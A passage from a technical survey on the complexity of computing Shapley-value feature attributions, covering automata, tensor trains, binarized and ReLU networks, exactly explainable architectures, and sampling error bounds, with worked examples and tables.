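Suppose the model is a weighted automaton with a matrix A_s for each symbol s, and the distribution is one with matrices P_s. To find the interventional value of a coalition S, we draw a random input z and run the model on the instance's values for the features in S and on z for the rest. Both automata can do this in step. Write ⊗ for the matrix of all products of an entry of one matrix with an entry of another. At position j, the combined automaton multiplies by

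K_j = (Σ P_s) ⊗ A_(x_j) if feature j is known

U_j = Σ (P_s ⊗ A_s) if feature j is unknown

with both sums over the symbols s. When the feature is known, the distribution still generates a value, so its hidden state moves on as usual, but the model reads x_j instead. When the feature is unknown, both automata read the same random symbol.

The value v(S) is now a start vector a, times n matrices, times an end vector b, and the matrix at position j depends only on whether S contains j. We can therefore sum over the coalitions position by position. Let the features arrive at random times, as in Owen's formula, and set M_j(t) = t·K_j + (1 − t)·U_j. Then

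φ(i) = ∫ a · M_1(t) ⋯ M_(i−1)(t) · (K_i − U_i) · M_(i+1)(t) ⋯ M_n(t) · b dt

with t running from 0 to 1. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each coalition, with the right weight, but a program never has to do that. It can go through the positions from left to right and store each entry of the running vector as a polynomial in t.

Marzouk and colleagues instead obtain the weights from a third automaton, which reads the coalition as a pattern, as in the algorithm for Markov chains, and outputs the coalition's weight. They combine all three automata and sum over patterns and random inputs. The baseline value function needs no separate treatment, because a hidden Markov model can generate the reference input with probability 1.

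Their version is polynomial but slow. The sizes they give imply that the running time for one score grows like n^9 times the squared sizes of the model and the distribution, where n is the number of features. For 30 features, n^9 is about 20 trillion. They note that such factors could be improved. Using polynomials in t reduces the n^9 factor to about n².

Decision trees, summed ensembles and linear regression models all convert into weighted automata in polynomial time, so the result also covers them. It extends earlier exact algorithms for trees, which assume either independent features or a background dataset. It adds little for linear regression, because the formula w_i · (x_i − E[x_i]) already gives the interventional scores under any distribution.

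### Where conditioning breaks the construction

One example has two features, x1 and x2, and a hidden state that is good or poor with equal probability. Given the state, the features are independent, and each is 1 with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the poor state. The model returns x1, and the instance to explain is (1,1).

Since the state never changes, the distribution's matrix for the symbol 1 is diagonal, with entries 3/4 and 1/4, and its matrix for 0 has entries 1/4 and 3/4. The model needs only a single number at each position, which is x1 at the first and 1 at the second. The matrix K_1 is then the identity, U_1 is diagonal with entries 3/4 and 1/4, and K_2 and U_2 are both the identity. The difference K_1 − U_1 has entries 1/4 and 3/4, so

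φ(x1) = 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 1/2

and φ(x2) = 0, because K_2 − U_2 is zero.

For the conditional value function, a known feature also restricts the random input, so we replace K_j by P_(x_j) ⊗ A_(x_j). The product then gives the total of F(z) · P(z) over the inputs that match the coalition. We still have to divide this total by the probability of a match to get the value.

| Coalition | Interventional value | Total over matching inputs | Probability of a match | Conditional value |
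|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {x1} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {x2} | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1 |

The conditional scores are 7/16 for x1 and 1/16 for x2. Dividing each term by its own probability is easy with four coalitions. But with many features, the method depends on adding up the coalitions position by position, and the terms can't be divided separately once they have been summed.

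The alternative is to build the divisors into the product, which requires an automaton that outputs 1 divided by the probability of a match. Marzouk and de la Higuera could build one for Markov chains, where this reciprocal splits into simple factors. In the example, the reciprocals are 1, 2, 2 and 16/5. They don't split into one factor per feature, because the last would then have to be 2 × 2 = 4.

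An automaton of size 2 can still produce these four numbers, but the size required can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose the sequence of features is cut in half. An automaton of size d passes only d numbers from the first half to the second, so a table of the reciprocals, with a row for each coalition in the first half and a column for each in the second, has rank at most d. Under the two-state distribution, after rescaling rows and columns, the entries have the form 1/(1 + R·R'), where R is the product of the likelihood ratios of the known features in the first half and R' is the same product for the second half. A feature's likelihood ratio is its probability of being 1 in the good state divided by its probability of being 1 in the poor state, which is 3 for both features above.

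If the ratios are different primes, all these products differ, and the table is an invertible Cauchy matrix of rank 2^(n/2). With 40 features, the automaton therefore needs a size over a million, although the distribution itself is an automaton of size 2. This argument rules out only the automaton construction, and the #P-hardness proofs are needed to rule out other methods.

### How the variants relate

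When the features are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions coincide, so every result for one holds for the other.

A baseline score is an interventional score for a distribution in which each absent feature takes its reference value with certainty. A dataset with a single row gives such a distribution, so Marzouk and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are at least as hard to compute as baseline scores for any class of distributions that includes the empirical ones. The same is true for product distributions, because setting every probability to 0 or 1 also gives such a distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, with independent features, computing Shapley scores is equivalent in difficulty to computing the model's average output. Baseline scores are therefore never harder to compute than that average.

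On empirical data, the reduction also works from interventional to baseline scores, because the interventional score is the average of the baseline scores over the data rows. The first two rows of the complexity table therefore agree in every column.

No such general ranking holds between the interventional and conditional value functions when features are dependent. Which is harder depends on the distribution, although the table might suggest that conditional scores are always at least as hard. One example is a dataset with only two rows, one all zeros and one all ones, where we explain the prediction for the all-ones instance. Knowing any single feature reveals the row, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Each conditional score is then (F(1,…,1) − F(0,…,0)) / (2n), which takes two evaluations of any model. The interventional scores are half the baseline scores for the all-zero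 reference input, and those are #P-hard for ensembles with weighted votes.

### Scores averaged over all inputs

A Shapley value scores a feature's contribution to one prediction. To measure the feature's importance to the whole model, Marzouk and colleagues average this score over all inputs, weighted by their probability. They prove that the averaged baseline and interventional scores can also be computed in polynomial time under hidden Markov distributions, for the same four kinds of model. In the proof, the automata read the input being explained as an additional sequence, and the computation sums over that sequence too.

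With this definition, however, the averaged interventional score is always 0. Swapping the instance x and the reference input r in a baseline explanation only changes the sign of each score. This is because changing the features one at a time from r to x, then undoing the changes in reverse order, gives each feature the opposite contribution on the way back, and all orders are equally likely. For the loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 become −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The averaged interventional score averages over all pairs of inputs drawn independently from the same distribution, so each pair is as likely as its swap and their scores cancel.

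The averaged conditional score is always 0 too, because averaging E[F(z) | z_S = x_S] over x gives E[F] for every coalition S. (A corollary in the appendix calls this averaged score #P-hard to compute under hidden Markov distributions. That is presumably a slip for the score of a single prediction, which is what the main table lists.)

Averaged baseline scores are informative because, by the same swap, they equal the interventional scores of the reference input with the signs reversed. For the loan rule with fair coin tosses and the reference input (0,0,0), they are 5/24, 1/12 and 1/12, the negatives of the scores found earlier for the applicant (0,0,0). They add up to 3/8, the average output minus the output on the reference input.

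Averaging baseline scores is therefore exactly as hard as computing interventional scores for one prediction. Marzouk and colleagues leave open the case of averaged baseline scores for voting ensembles with independent features, and this equivalence shows that it is #P-hard. People often average the absolute values of the scores instead, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. The automaton construction doesn't cover this measure because it can only add and multiply.

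### Tensor trains

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz extend the interventional results to tensor trains, a larger family of models. A tensor is a table with one entry for each combination of feature values, so for 30 binary features it has more than a billion entries. A tensor train stores the same table as a chain, with a small matrix for each value of each feature. The entry for an input is the product of the matrices for its feature values. With 10-by-10 matrices, the chain for 30 binary features has about 6,000 numbers. A tensor train is like a weighted automaton whose matrices can change from one position to the next.

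If the model and the distribution are both tensor trains, computing exact interventional scores takes polynomial time. On a parallel computer with polynomially many processors, it takes only polylogarithmic time, meaning that the time is bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. This works because a chain of matrices can be multiplied in any grouping. The processors multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously, which reduces 30 matrices to 15, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each matrix multiplication is also fast, because the processors compute all the products of entries at once and then add them in pairs. The total time grows like the square of a logarithm.

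The same bound holds for decision trees, summed ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, all of which convert into tensor trains quickly in parallel. The distributions can be independent, empirical, Markovian, hidden Markov, or given by Born machines, which are probability models borrowed from quantum physics.

The construction yields a single tensor train that contains the scores of all features for all instances, so one can build it once and reuse it. However, its matrices are large, because the part that supplies the coalition weights has matrices of width n², or 900 for 30 features. If the model and the distribution each have width 10, the combined matrices have width 90,000. Fixing the arrival time t removes the coalition-weight part and reduces the width to 100. Quadrature over t then gives the scores, as before.

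Tensor networks generalise tensor trains by connecting small arrays in any pattern, not only in a line. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz give an exact method for these too, but prove that computing the scores is #P-hard in general. A CNF formula with short clauses is easy to convert into a tensor network. Each clause becomes a small array with 1 for the settings that make the clause true and 0 for the others, and further arrays copy each variable to the clauses in which it occurs. The network outputs 1 exactly when every clause is true, so by efficiency the number of satisfying assignments can be computed from its scores. A cut between two neighbouring features in a tensor train crosses a single link, which limits how much information has to pass from one side to the other, whereas every balanced cut in a general network may cross many links.

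### A value function based on guarantees

The value functions discussed so far use the model's outputs, either averaged or for a single input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) advocates one based on logic. A coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. For a numerical output, the prediction counts as the same if it stays within a chosen tolerance.

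A small regression tree motivates the logic-based value function. The tree outputs 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 for x2 = 0 and 3/2 for x2 = 1. Suppose the features are independent fair coin tosses and the instance is (1,1). Fixing x1 at 1 determines the output, yet under the interventional value function x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/4. Fixing x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, but fixing it after x2 lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Under the logic-based value function, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

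Létoffé and colleagues report that nobody has devised a polynomial-time algorithm for these scores. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling. For complex models, it also checks guarantees against only a sample of inputs, so a coalition counts as sufficient if every matching row in that sample has the same prediction as the instance.

Computing exact scores is #P-hard in this sampled version. The reduction starts from a monotone 2CNF formula and creates one row for each clause, with zeros for the clause's variables and ones everywhere else. The model rejects all these rows and accepts the instance (1,…,1). A coalition excludes a row exactly when it contains one of the clause's variables, and it is sufficient when it excludes every row. This happens exactly when setting the coalition's variables to 1 and the others to 0 satisfies the formula. The logic-based scores therefore equal the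 formula's baseline scores, which are #P-hard to compute by Kara and colleagues' equivalence with model counting. For the loan rule, the rows are (0,1,1) and (1,0,0), and the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The same difficulty arises for decision trees, even when the guarantee covers all inputs. We can build a tree that searches for the first feature equal to 0, then tests the later features that share a clause with it and rejects if any of them is also 0. It has roughly one leaf per clause and one per feature. To guarantee acceptance of (1,…,1), a coalition must again contain a variable from every clause. The logic-based scores of decision trees are therefore #P-hard to compute, although their baseline and interventional scores are easy and one pass over the tree can check whether a given coalition is sufficient.

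### One prediction, four answers

For the same regression tree and the instance (1,1), suppose the two features always agree, with (0,0) and (1,1) equally likely. The four value functions then give four different explanations.

| Value function | What the scores divide up | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline, reference (0,0) | the change in output from (0,0) to (1,1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| interventional | the change from the average output as known features replace random ones | 1/4 | 1/2 |
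| conditional | the change in the expected output as one learns the features | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| logic-based | the guarantee that the output stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |

These rows divide the credit too differently to approximate one another. The interventional scores give x2 twice as much credit as x1, the conditional scores give them equal credit, and the logic-based scores give all the credit to x1. The baseline and interventional scores both depend on the model's output of 3/2 for the input (0,1), which never occurs in the data. The conditional scores don't use that output, but they would be the same for a model that used only one of the two features and returned 1 on (1,1) and −1/2 on (0,0).

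Ease of computation alone is therefore no reason to prefer a value function. If an analyst wants to know what the applicant's known features imply about the decision, an exact interventional score measures something else, even if it is fast to compute. An approximate conditional score, or an exact one under a Markov chain that fits the data reasonably well, may be more useful. If the analyst wants to know how the model responds to its inputs, the interventional score is a natural choice, and would be even if it were slow to compute.

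The distinction is easy to miss because software often makes the choice for the user. Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, a popular method that estimates scores for any model, typically computes interventional scores. Létoffé and colleagues measured how much the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data about income and close to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but the iris result doesn't support this. Since the two tools estimate different quantities, we can't tell from low overlap which ranking is wrong.

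## Which neural networks can still be explained exactly?

Exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for neural networks in general, but they are tractable for a narrow network of any depth if its weights and activations take only two values. For ordinary networks, an algorithm can sometimes find exact values by proving that many coalitions give the same result.

### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, every weight is 1 or −1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, which can be any number. It outputs 1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise.

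Each input to such a neuron raises the total by 1 if its sign matches its weight's, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. The neuron therefore fires exactly when at least R of its inputs match, where the threshold R is a whole number that depends on the constant.

A network can compute the loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3) with two hidden neurons. One fires if x1 is present, and the other fires if at least one of x2 and x3 is present. The output neuron fires if both hidden neurons do.

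In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz ask how the difficulty depends on a binarized network's depth (its number of layers), its width (the largest number of neurons in a layer) and its thresholds. They use parameterized complexity, which measures running time in terms of the input size n and a second number k, such as the width. A problem can behave in three ways:

- It is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm takes time g(k) · n^c, where g can be any computable function but c is a constant.
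- It is in the class XP if the time is polynomial for each fixed k, but with a degree that may grow with k, as in n^k.
- It is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard even for some fixed value of k.

For n = 100 and k = 10, 2^k · n is about 100,000, while n^k is 10^20.

| Parameter | Exact interventional scores |
|---|---|
| depth | para-NP-hard (one hidden layer is enough) |
| width | XP |
| width and thresholds together | fixed-parameter tractable |

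#### Why shallow networks are hard

The hardness proof turns a CNF formula with three literals per clause into a network with one hidden neuron per clause. Each hidden neuron fires if at least one of its clause's literals is true, and the output neuron fires if all the hidden neurons do. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, one can compute the number of satisfying assignments from the Shapley values.

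Every hidden neuron in this network has a threshold of 1, so small thresholds in the hidden layer do not make exact Shapley values easier to compute if the layer can be wide.

The construction connects each hidden neuron to only three features, although the strict definition has no weight of 0. A larger network with one hidden layer avoids this problem. Let s be the sum of all the features, each 1 or −1. Then

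s² − (s − 2x_i)² − (s − 2x_j)² + (s − 2x_i − 2x_j)² = 8·x_i·x_j

Each bracket is a sum of all the features with weights of 1 or −1, and neurons with different thresholds can together compute its square. The output neuron can therefore add up products of two features, so it can count the false clauses of a monotone 2CNF formula and fire only if there are none.

#### From a narrow network to a tensor train

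Marzouk, Bassan and Katz convert a narrow network into a tensor train, for which exact interventional scores are tractable.

Converting the network to a tensor train starts with one counter for each neuron in the first hidden layer. The counter goes up by 1 whenever a feature matches its weight, and stops at R. After the last feature, the neuron fires if its counter has reached R. Running all the counters at once gives a tensor train with one state for each combination of counts.

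The remaining layers receive only the pattern of which first-layer neurons fired. A first layer with W neurons has at most 2^W such patterns, so one can run the rest of the network on each pattern and store the outputs in a table. Depth therefore adds only the computation time for these runs.

The loan network has two counters that stop at 1, so there are four combinations of counter values. If a fair coin toss sets each input, the counter for x1 reaches 1 with probability 1/2, and the counter for x2 and x3 reaches 1 with probability 3/4. The table gives output 1 only if both counters have reached 1, so the average output is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, as before.

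If every threshold is at most R, there are up to (R + 1)^W combinations. The paper gives the running time as R^W times a polynomial, which leaves out the count of zero. For R = 1, that bound would be polynomial, which would make counting satisfying assignments easy. R is at most n, or n + 1 for a neuron that never fires, so for a fixed width the number of combinations is polynomial in n, with a degree that grows with W. If R is also fixed, the number doesn't depend on n. The table shows how quickly the number of combinations grows.

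| Width W | Combinations for R = 3 | Combinations for R = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 51 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,601 |
| 3 | 64 | 132,651 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 345 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 10^17 |

With 100 independent features, W = 5 and R = 3, one pass through the features updates at most 1,024 combinations per feature, each in two ways. Computing the average output therefore takes about 200,000 steps, compared with 10^30 possible inputs.

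High thresholds take as little computation as low ones, because a neuron that needs 98 matches out of 100 fails once it has three mismatches, and an algorithm can count those instead. Thresholds near the middle take the most computation, and a neuron with 100 inputs and no constant has a threshold of 51. Trained networks are therefore unlikely to be in the easiest class by accident. However, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have trained binarized networks with low thresholds to make them easier to verify, and the same constraint would make exact Shapley values easier to compute.

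### Compiling a network into a circuit

In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) take another approach. They compile a binarized network into a deterministic and decomposable circuit, then run the algorithm of Arenas and colleagues on it.

They first write each neuron as a Boolean formula. Let c(k, t) be true if at least t of the neuron's first k inputs match their weights. Then

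c(k, t) = c(k−1, t) OR (input k matches AND c(k−1, t−1))

One method builds a single formula for the whole network by starting from the features and inserting each layer's formulas into those of the next. It keeps the formula in CNF and simplifies it with a satisfiability solver at each step. It then compiles the formula into a sentential decision diagram, which generalises an OBDD and can be converted into a circuit in linear time.

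One small example network has three features, three hidden neurons and twelve weights. The formula shows that the network checks whether at most one feature is present. If each feature is independently present with probability 1/2, then for the instance (1,0,0) the present feature has a Shapley value of −1/6 and the other two have 1/3 each.

Bertossi and León trained a network to predict whether house prices in a Californian neighbourhood are above average. It had 13 yes-or-no features and one hidden layer of 13 neurons. The CNF formula had 2,391 clauses and took 1.3 hours to build, but compiling it into a circuit of 18,671 nodes took only 0.83 seconds. Computing all the scores for 100 instances then took 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for a direct calculation from the network's outputs. The circuit was therefore about 110 times faster, or between five and six times faster counting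 the time to build and compile the formula.

The experiment shows that the method works, but it provides little evidence about larger networks. Thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 possible inputs, which is less than the number of nodes in the circuit. A program could store all the outputs in a table and average out one feature at a time to get every coalition value for an instance in about 100,000 steps. The direct calculation took more than four minutes per instance, so the speed-up is partly due to a slow baseline.

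The method has no theoretical guarantee of scaling either. Compiling the formula takes time exponential in its treewidth, which was 12, the highest possible value for 13 variables. Building the formula can also take exponential time. Bertossi and León avoided auxiliary variables because removing them later could make the circuit non-deterministic. Deutch and colleagues did remove such variables from their circuits in linear time, so there may be a faster way to build the formula.

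### Bounding the scores of an ordinary network

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for networks with ordinary weights. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each score and narrows the gap until they meet. Stopping early still gives a guaranteed range for each score.

The algorithm uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification, which aims to prove facts about a network's output over a range of inputs. The simplest form starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer.

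#### One split

Take the ReLU network for the loan rule again:

F = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x1) − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3))

We can use it to find the baseline score of x1 for the instance (1,1,1) and the reference input (0,0,0). A feature is then 1 if it is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 without x1, so the marginal contribution of x1 is

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3))

To cover all coalitions at once, let x2 and x3 be any numbers from 0 to 1. Then 1 − x2 − x3 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU and the contribution both lie between 0 and 1. So far, we know only that the score is between 0 and 1.

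We next split the coalitions into those with x2 and those without it. If x2 = 1, then 1 − x2 − x3 is never positive, so the contribution is exactly 1 whether or not x3 is present. If x2 = 0, the bounds on the contribution are still 0 and 1. Each group has half the total Shapley weight, so the score is between 1/2 and 1. Splitting the group without x2 by whether x3 is present gives the exact score.

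| Part | Weight | Contribution of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| with x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| without x2, with x3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| without x2 and x3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The score is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, as before. There are four coalitions, but three parts were enough.

The weights have a simple formula. Suppose a part fixes s features, of which it includes r and excludes s − r. If the scored feature arrives at time t, the r included features have all arrived and the others have not with probability t^r · (1 − t)^(s−r). Averaging over t gives

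r! (s − r)! / (s + 1)! = 1 / ((s + 1) · binom(s, r))

The features that the part leaves open don't affect its weight. In general, the lower bound on a score is the sum of each part's weight times its lower bound, and the upper bound is the same sum with upper bounds. Boetius and colleagues split the parts that contribute most to the remaining gap, splitting each one on a feature to which the result is especially sensitive. When they use a background dataset, they average the bounds over its rows.

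#### Linear models and the worst case

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is the same for every coalition, but plain interval bounds on it can still be wide. Take F = 2 + 3·x1 − x2 + 5·x3 with the same instance and reference input. The output lies between 4 and 10 with x1 and between 1 and 7 without it, so subtracting the intervals puts the contribution between −3 and 9. Linear bound propagation carries linear expressions through the network instead of intervals, so the terms for x2 and x3 cancel. This leaves a contribution of exactly 3, and the algorithm stops without splitting.

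A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so Boetius and colleagues expect the algorithm to stop early on many networks. The algorithm finishes only once the contribution is constant on every part, not just linear as they suggest. In the loan example, the contribution without x2 equals x3, which is linear, but its lower and upper bounds are 0 and 1.

Their main algorithm computes all features' scores together to avoid repeating work. It bounds the coalition values instead of the marginal contributions, so it no longer stops immediately on linear models. In the linear example, the coalition values range from 1 to 10, so before the first split each score is only known to lie between −9 and 9. Every feature with a nonzero effect can change the coalition value until it is fixed, so the algorithm as published has to fix all such features, in every combination, before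 the bounds meet.

Even bounding the contributions directly can take exponential time. If a network computes parity (whether an odd number of features equal 1), each contribution is 1 or −1, depending on the other features. The bounds for a part with even one open feature are therefore no better than −1 and 1. With 30 features, the algorithm must check more than 500 million coalitions for each score. The circuit algorithm is fast on parity because parity has a small OBDD.

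### How well the bounds work in practice

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with the shap package's program that enumerates all coalitions. They trained small networks on standard tabular datasets and used 100 background rows and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times in seconds over ten instances. "Within 10%" means that half the gap between a score's bounds is at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

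| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
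| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, Verified SHAP found no tight bounds. Users can often recognise such cases early because the width of the initial bounds is a good predictor of how many parts the algorithm will need.

Enumeration failed on the larger datasets because it ran out of memory, not time. Automobile has 32 times as many coalitions as German credit, so enumerating them in small batches might take around 32 · 9 = 288 seconds, slightly less than Verified SHAP, though this estimate is rough because the networks differ in size. Verified SHAP may therefore have only a small advantage over batched enumeration for exact scores on tabular data.

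The bounds are a clearer advance when there are more features. By the same estimate, enumeration would take about two and a half hours for 30 features, 27 days for 38 and more than 300,000 years for 60. However, 10% of the output is a wide margin with 60 features. If all the scores were positive and added up to the output, they would average less than 2% of it, so these bounds could identify only a few dominant features.

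The largest exact result was for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares, which took Verified SHAP 34 seconds even though there are more than 10^19 coalitions. Boetius and colleagues explain this speed by the value being constant across many coalitions. One likely reason is that absent squares were set to zero, which probably means black, and much of such an image is already black. The run had 512 rounds with at most 4,096 splits each, so it created at most about two million parts, which is the number of coalitions of 21 features. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can handle 64 features that all matter.

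On the mushroom data, the time needed to compute exact scores grew only linearly as the hidden layer went from one neuron to 32,768. Nearly all of these networks classified the data perfectly, so they had probably learned similar functions. The time also varied with the type of network. It was 25 seconds for the standard ReLU network, 199 seconds for one with extra connections that skip layers, and 670 seconds for one that used the tanh function in place of ReLU.

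#### Comparison with sampling

Most people estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. Boetius and colleagues ran two such methods, KernelSHAP and TreeMSR, with the largest samples that fitted in memory. Neither matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP on the mushroom, credit default and automobile data. A single run was much faster than Verified SHAP, but they couldn't tell from it how large the error was, so they repeated each estimate 100 times. The 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three datasets, while Verified SHAP took 25, 133 and 316 seconds to compute exact scores.

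This comparison makes sampling look somewhat worse than it is. A few runs would be enough for a rough idea of the error, and averaging 100 runs would give a better estimate than any single run. Sampling is still the practical choice for a quick explanation.

Exact scores are also useful for testing estimators. Researchers have usually tested them on small problems or tree models, where exact values are easy to compute. On the neural networks, the newer LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests. The accuracy of TreeMSR varied widely between datasets, which was not obvious from its results on tree models.

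### Networks designed for exact scores

A network can also be designed so that its exact scores are easy to compute. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose hidden units act as ANDs. Each unit depends on a set of features and outputs 0 if any of them is absent. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units. Because Shapley values are linear, each unit can be treated as a separate game, and its features share its contribution equally. A single run of the network therefore gives all the scores.

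For the loan rule, the units would be the three products in its polynomial, x1·x2 + x1·x3 − x1·x2·x3. On the instance (1,1,1), x1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and x2 and x3 get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. These are the baseline scores, and the network's design fixes the reference input at zero. A user can't get interventional or conditional scores in the same way.

The number of units also limits what the network can represent. An OR of 30 features, written as a sum of ANDs, has a term for every nonempty set of features, so representing it would take more than a billion units. Chen and colleagues argue that trained networks seem to need few such terms. When they calculated the terms for several ordinary networks, most were close to zero.

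The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly in the paper's tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, HarsanyiNet classified 89% of the images correctly. Shallow ShapNet, an earlier exact design that combines only a few features at a time, reached 20%. Its deeper version reached 74%, but its Shapley values were no longer exact. On three tabular datasets, the three designs were within about three percentage points of one another. For images, though, HarsanyiNet assigns credit to positions in an intermediate layer, each of which summarises a patch of the image, rather than to pixels.

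Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train a network to output one score per feature and use the sum of the scores as its prediction. They report that it predicts about as well as leading methods for tabular data, and that its scores are more accurate than those of FastSHAP, another learned estimator. But the network learns the scores, so its design doesn't guarantee that they are exact Shapley values. They always add up to the prediction, but so would scores that gave all the credit to one feature.

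## What accuracy can sampling guarantee?

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the model's output over all orders in which the features can be added, so it can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of orders. If the model's output is bounded, the number of orders needed for a given accuracy barely depends on the number of features. This holds even for many models whose exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute. However, the guarantee bounds the absolute error, so it is of little use for very small Shapley values.

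### Additive and multiplicative error

An estimate has additive error ε if it is within ε of the true score, and multiplicative error ε if it is within a factor of 1 ± ε of it. A random sample can be unrepresentative, so a sampling guarantee also allows a small probability δ of failure. The bounds that Boetius and colleagues compute for neural networks have no such exception and always hold.

Suppose a model with 20 yes-or-no features outputs 1 if the first ten are present and the last ten are absent, and 0 otherwise. Under the baseline value function, with the instance (1,…,1) and the reference input (0,…,0), only the coalition of the first ten features has value 1. Adding the first feature raises the value from 0 to 1 if it comes tenth, right after the other nine in that coalition. In every other order it changes nothing. It comes tenth in this way in 9! · 10! of the 20! orders, so its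 score is 1/1,847,560, or about 0.0000005.

An estimate of 0 for this score has a tiny additive error but a multiplicative error of 100%. Sampling will usually give this estimate, because in a sample of 100,000 orders, the chance that the first feature never makes a difference is about 95%.

### The basic guarantee

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derive a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose we average m independent random numbers from a range of width r. According to the inequality, the average is off from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most

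2 · exp(−2mε²/r²)

If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so their range is r = 2. We draw m random orders and record feature i's marginal contribution in each. The average of these contributions has expected value φ(i), and it differs from φ(i) by ε or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−mε²/2).

One order provides a marginal contribution for every feature, so we can use the same m orders for all n scores. This makes the errors of different features dependent, but the probability that at least one score is off by ε or more is still at most the sum of the n individual probabilities, 2n · exp(−mε²/2). This is at most δ if

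m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

For 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 20,000 · ln(800), or about 133,700 orders. Each order takes 21 evaluations of v, one for the empty coalition and one after adding each feature, for a total of about 2.8 million. But 20 features have only 1,048,576 coalitions, so evaluating v on all of them would take less computation and give the exact scores.

The table shows how many evaluations the bound requires for δ = 0.05.

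| Features | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,000 | 1.3 million | 132 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 28,000 | 2.8 million | 281 million | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 44,000 | 4.4 million | 440 million | 1.07 billion |
| 100 | 168,000 | 16.8 million | 1.7 billion | 10^30 |

Sampling starts to need fewer evaluations than enumeration at 15 features for ε = 0.1, at 22 for ε = 0.01 and at 29 for ε = 0.001. Each extra feature doubles the number of evaluations for enumeration, while the number for sampling grows only slightly faster than the number of features, n. Each further decimal digit of accuracy, however, requires 100 times as many sampling evaluations.

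#### When fewer orders are enough

Knowing more about the game can lower this worst-case bound. If adding a feature never lowers the output, the marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1, and a quarter as many sampled orders are enough. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, this takes about 700,000 evaluations, fewer than enumeration requires.

Maleki and colleagues also give a bound for when the variance σ² of a feature's marginal contributions is known. It requires σ²/(δε²) orders for that feature. With a standard deviation of 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 orders, compared with about 73,800 from Hoeffding's inequality for a single feature. But the variance is rarely known in advance.

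An earlier method by Javier Castro and co-workers also assumes a known variance, but uses a confidence interval based on the normal distribution. Maleki and colleagues object that this interval is correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Estimating the variance from the sample adds another source of error. In the model with a single winning coalition, for example, the sampled contributions of the first feature are usually all 0, so the estimated variance is also 0 and the interval contains only the wrong value 0.

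#### Errors relative to the scores

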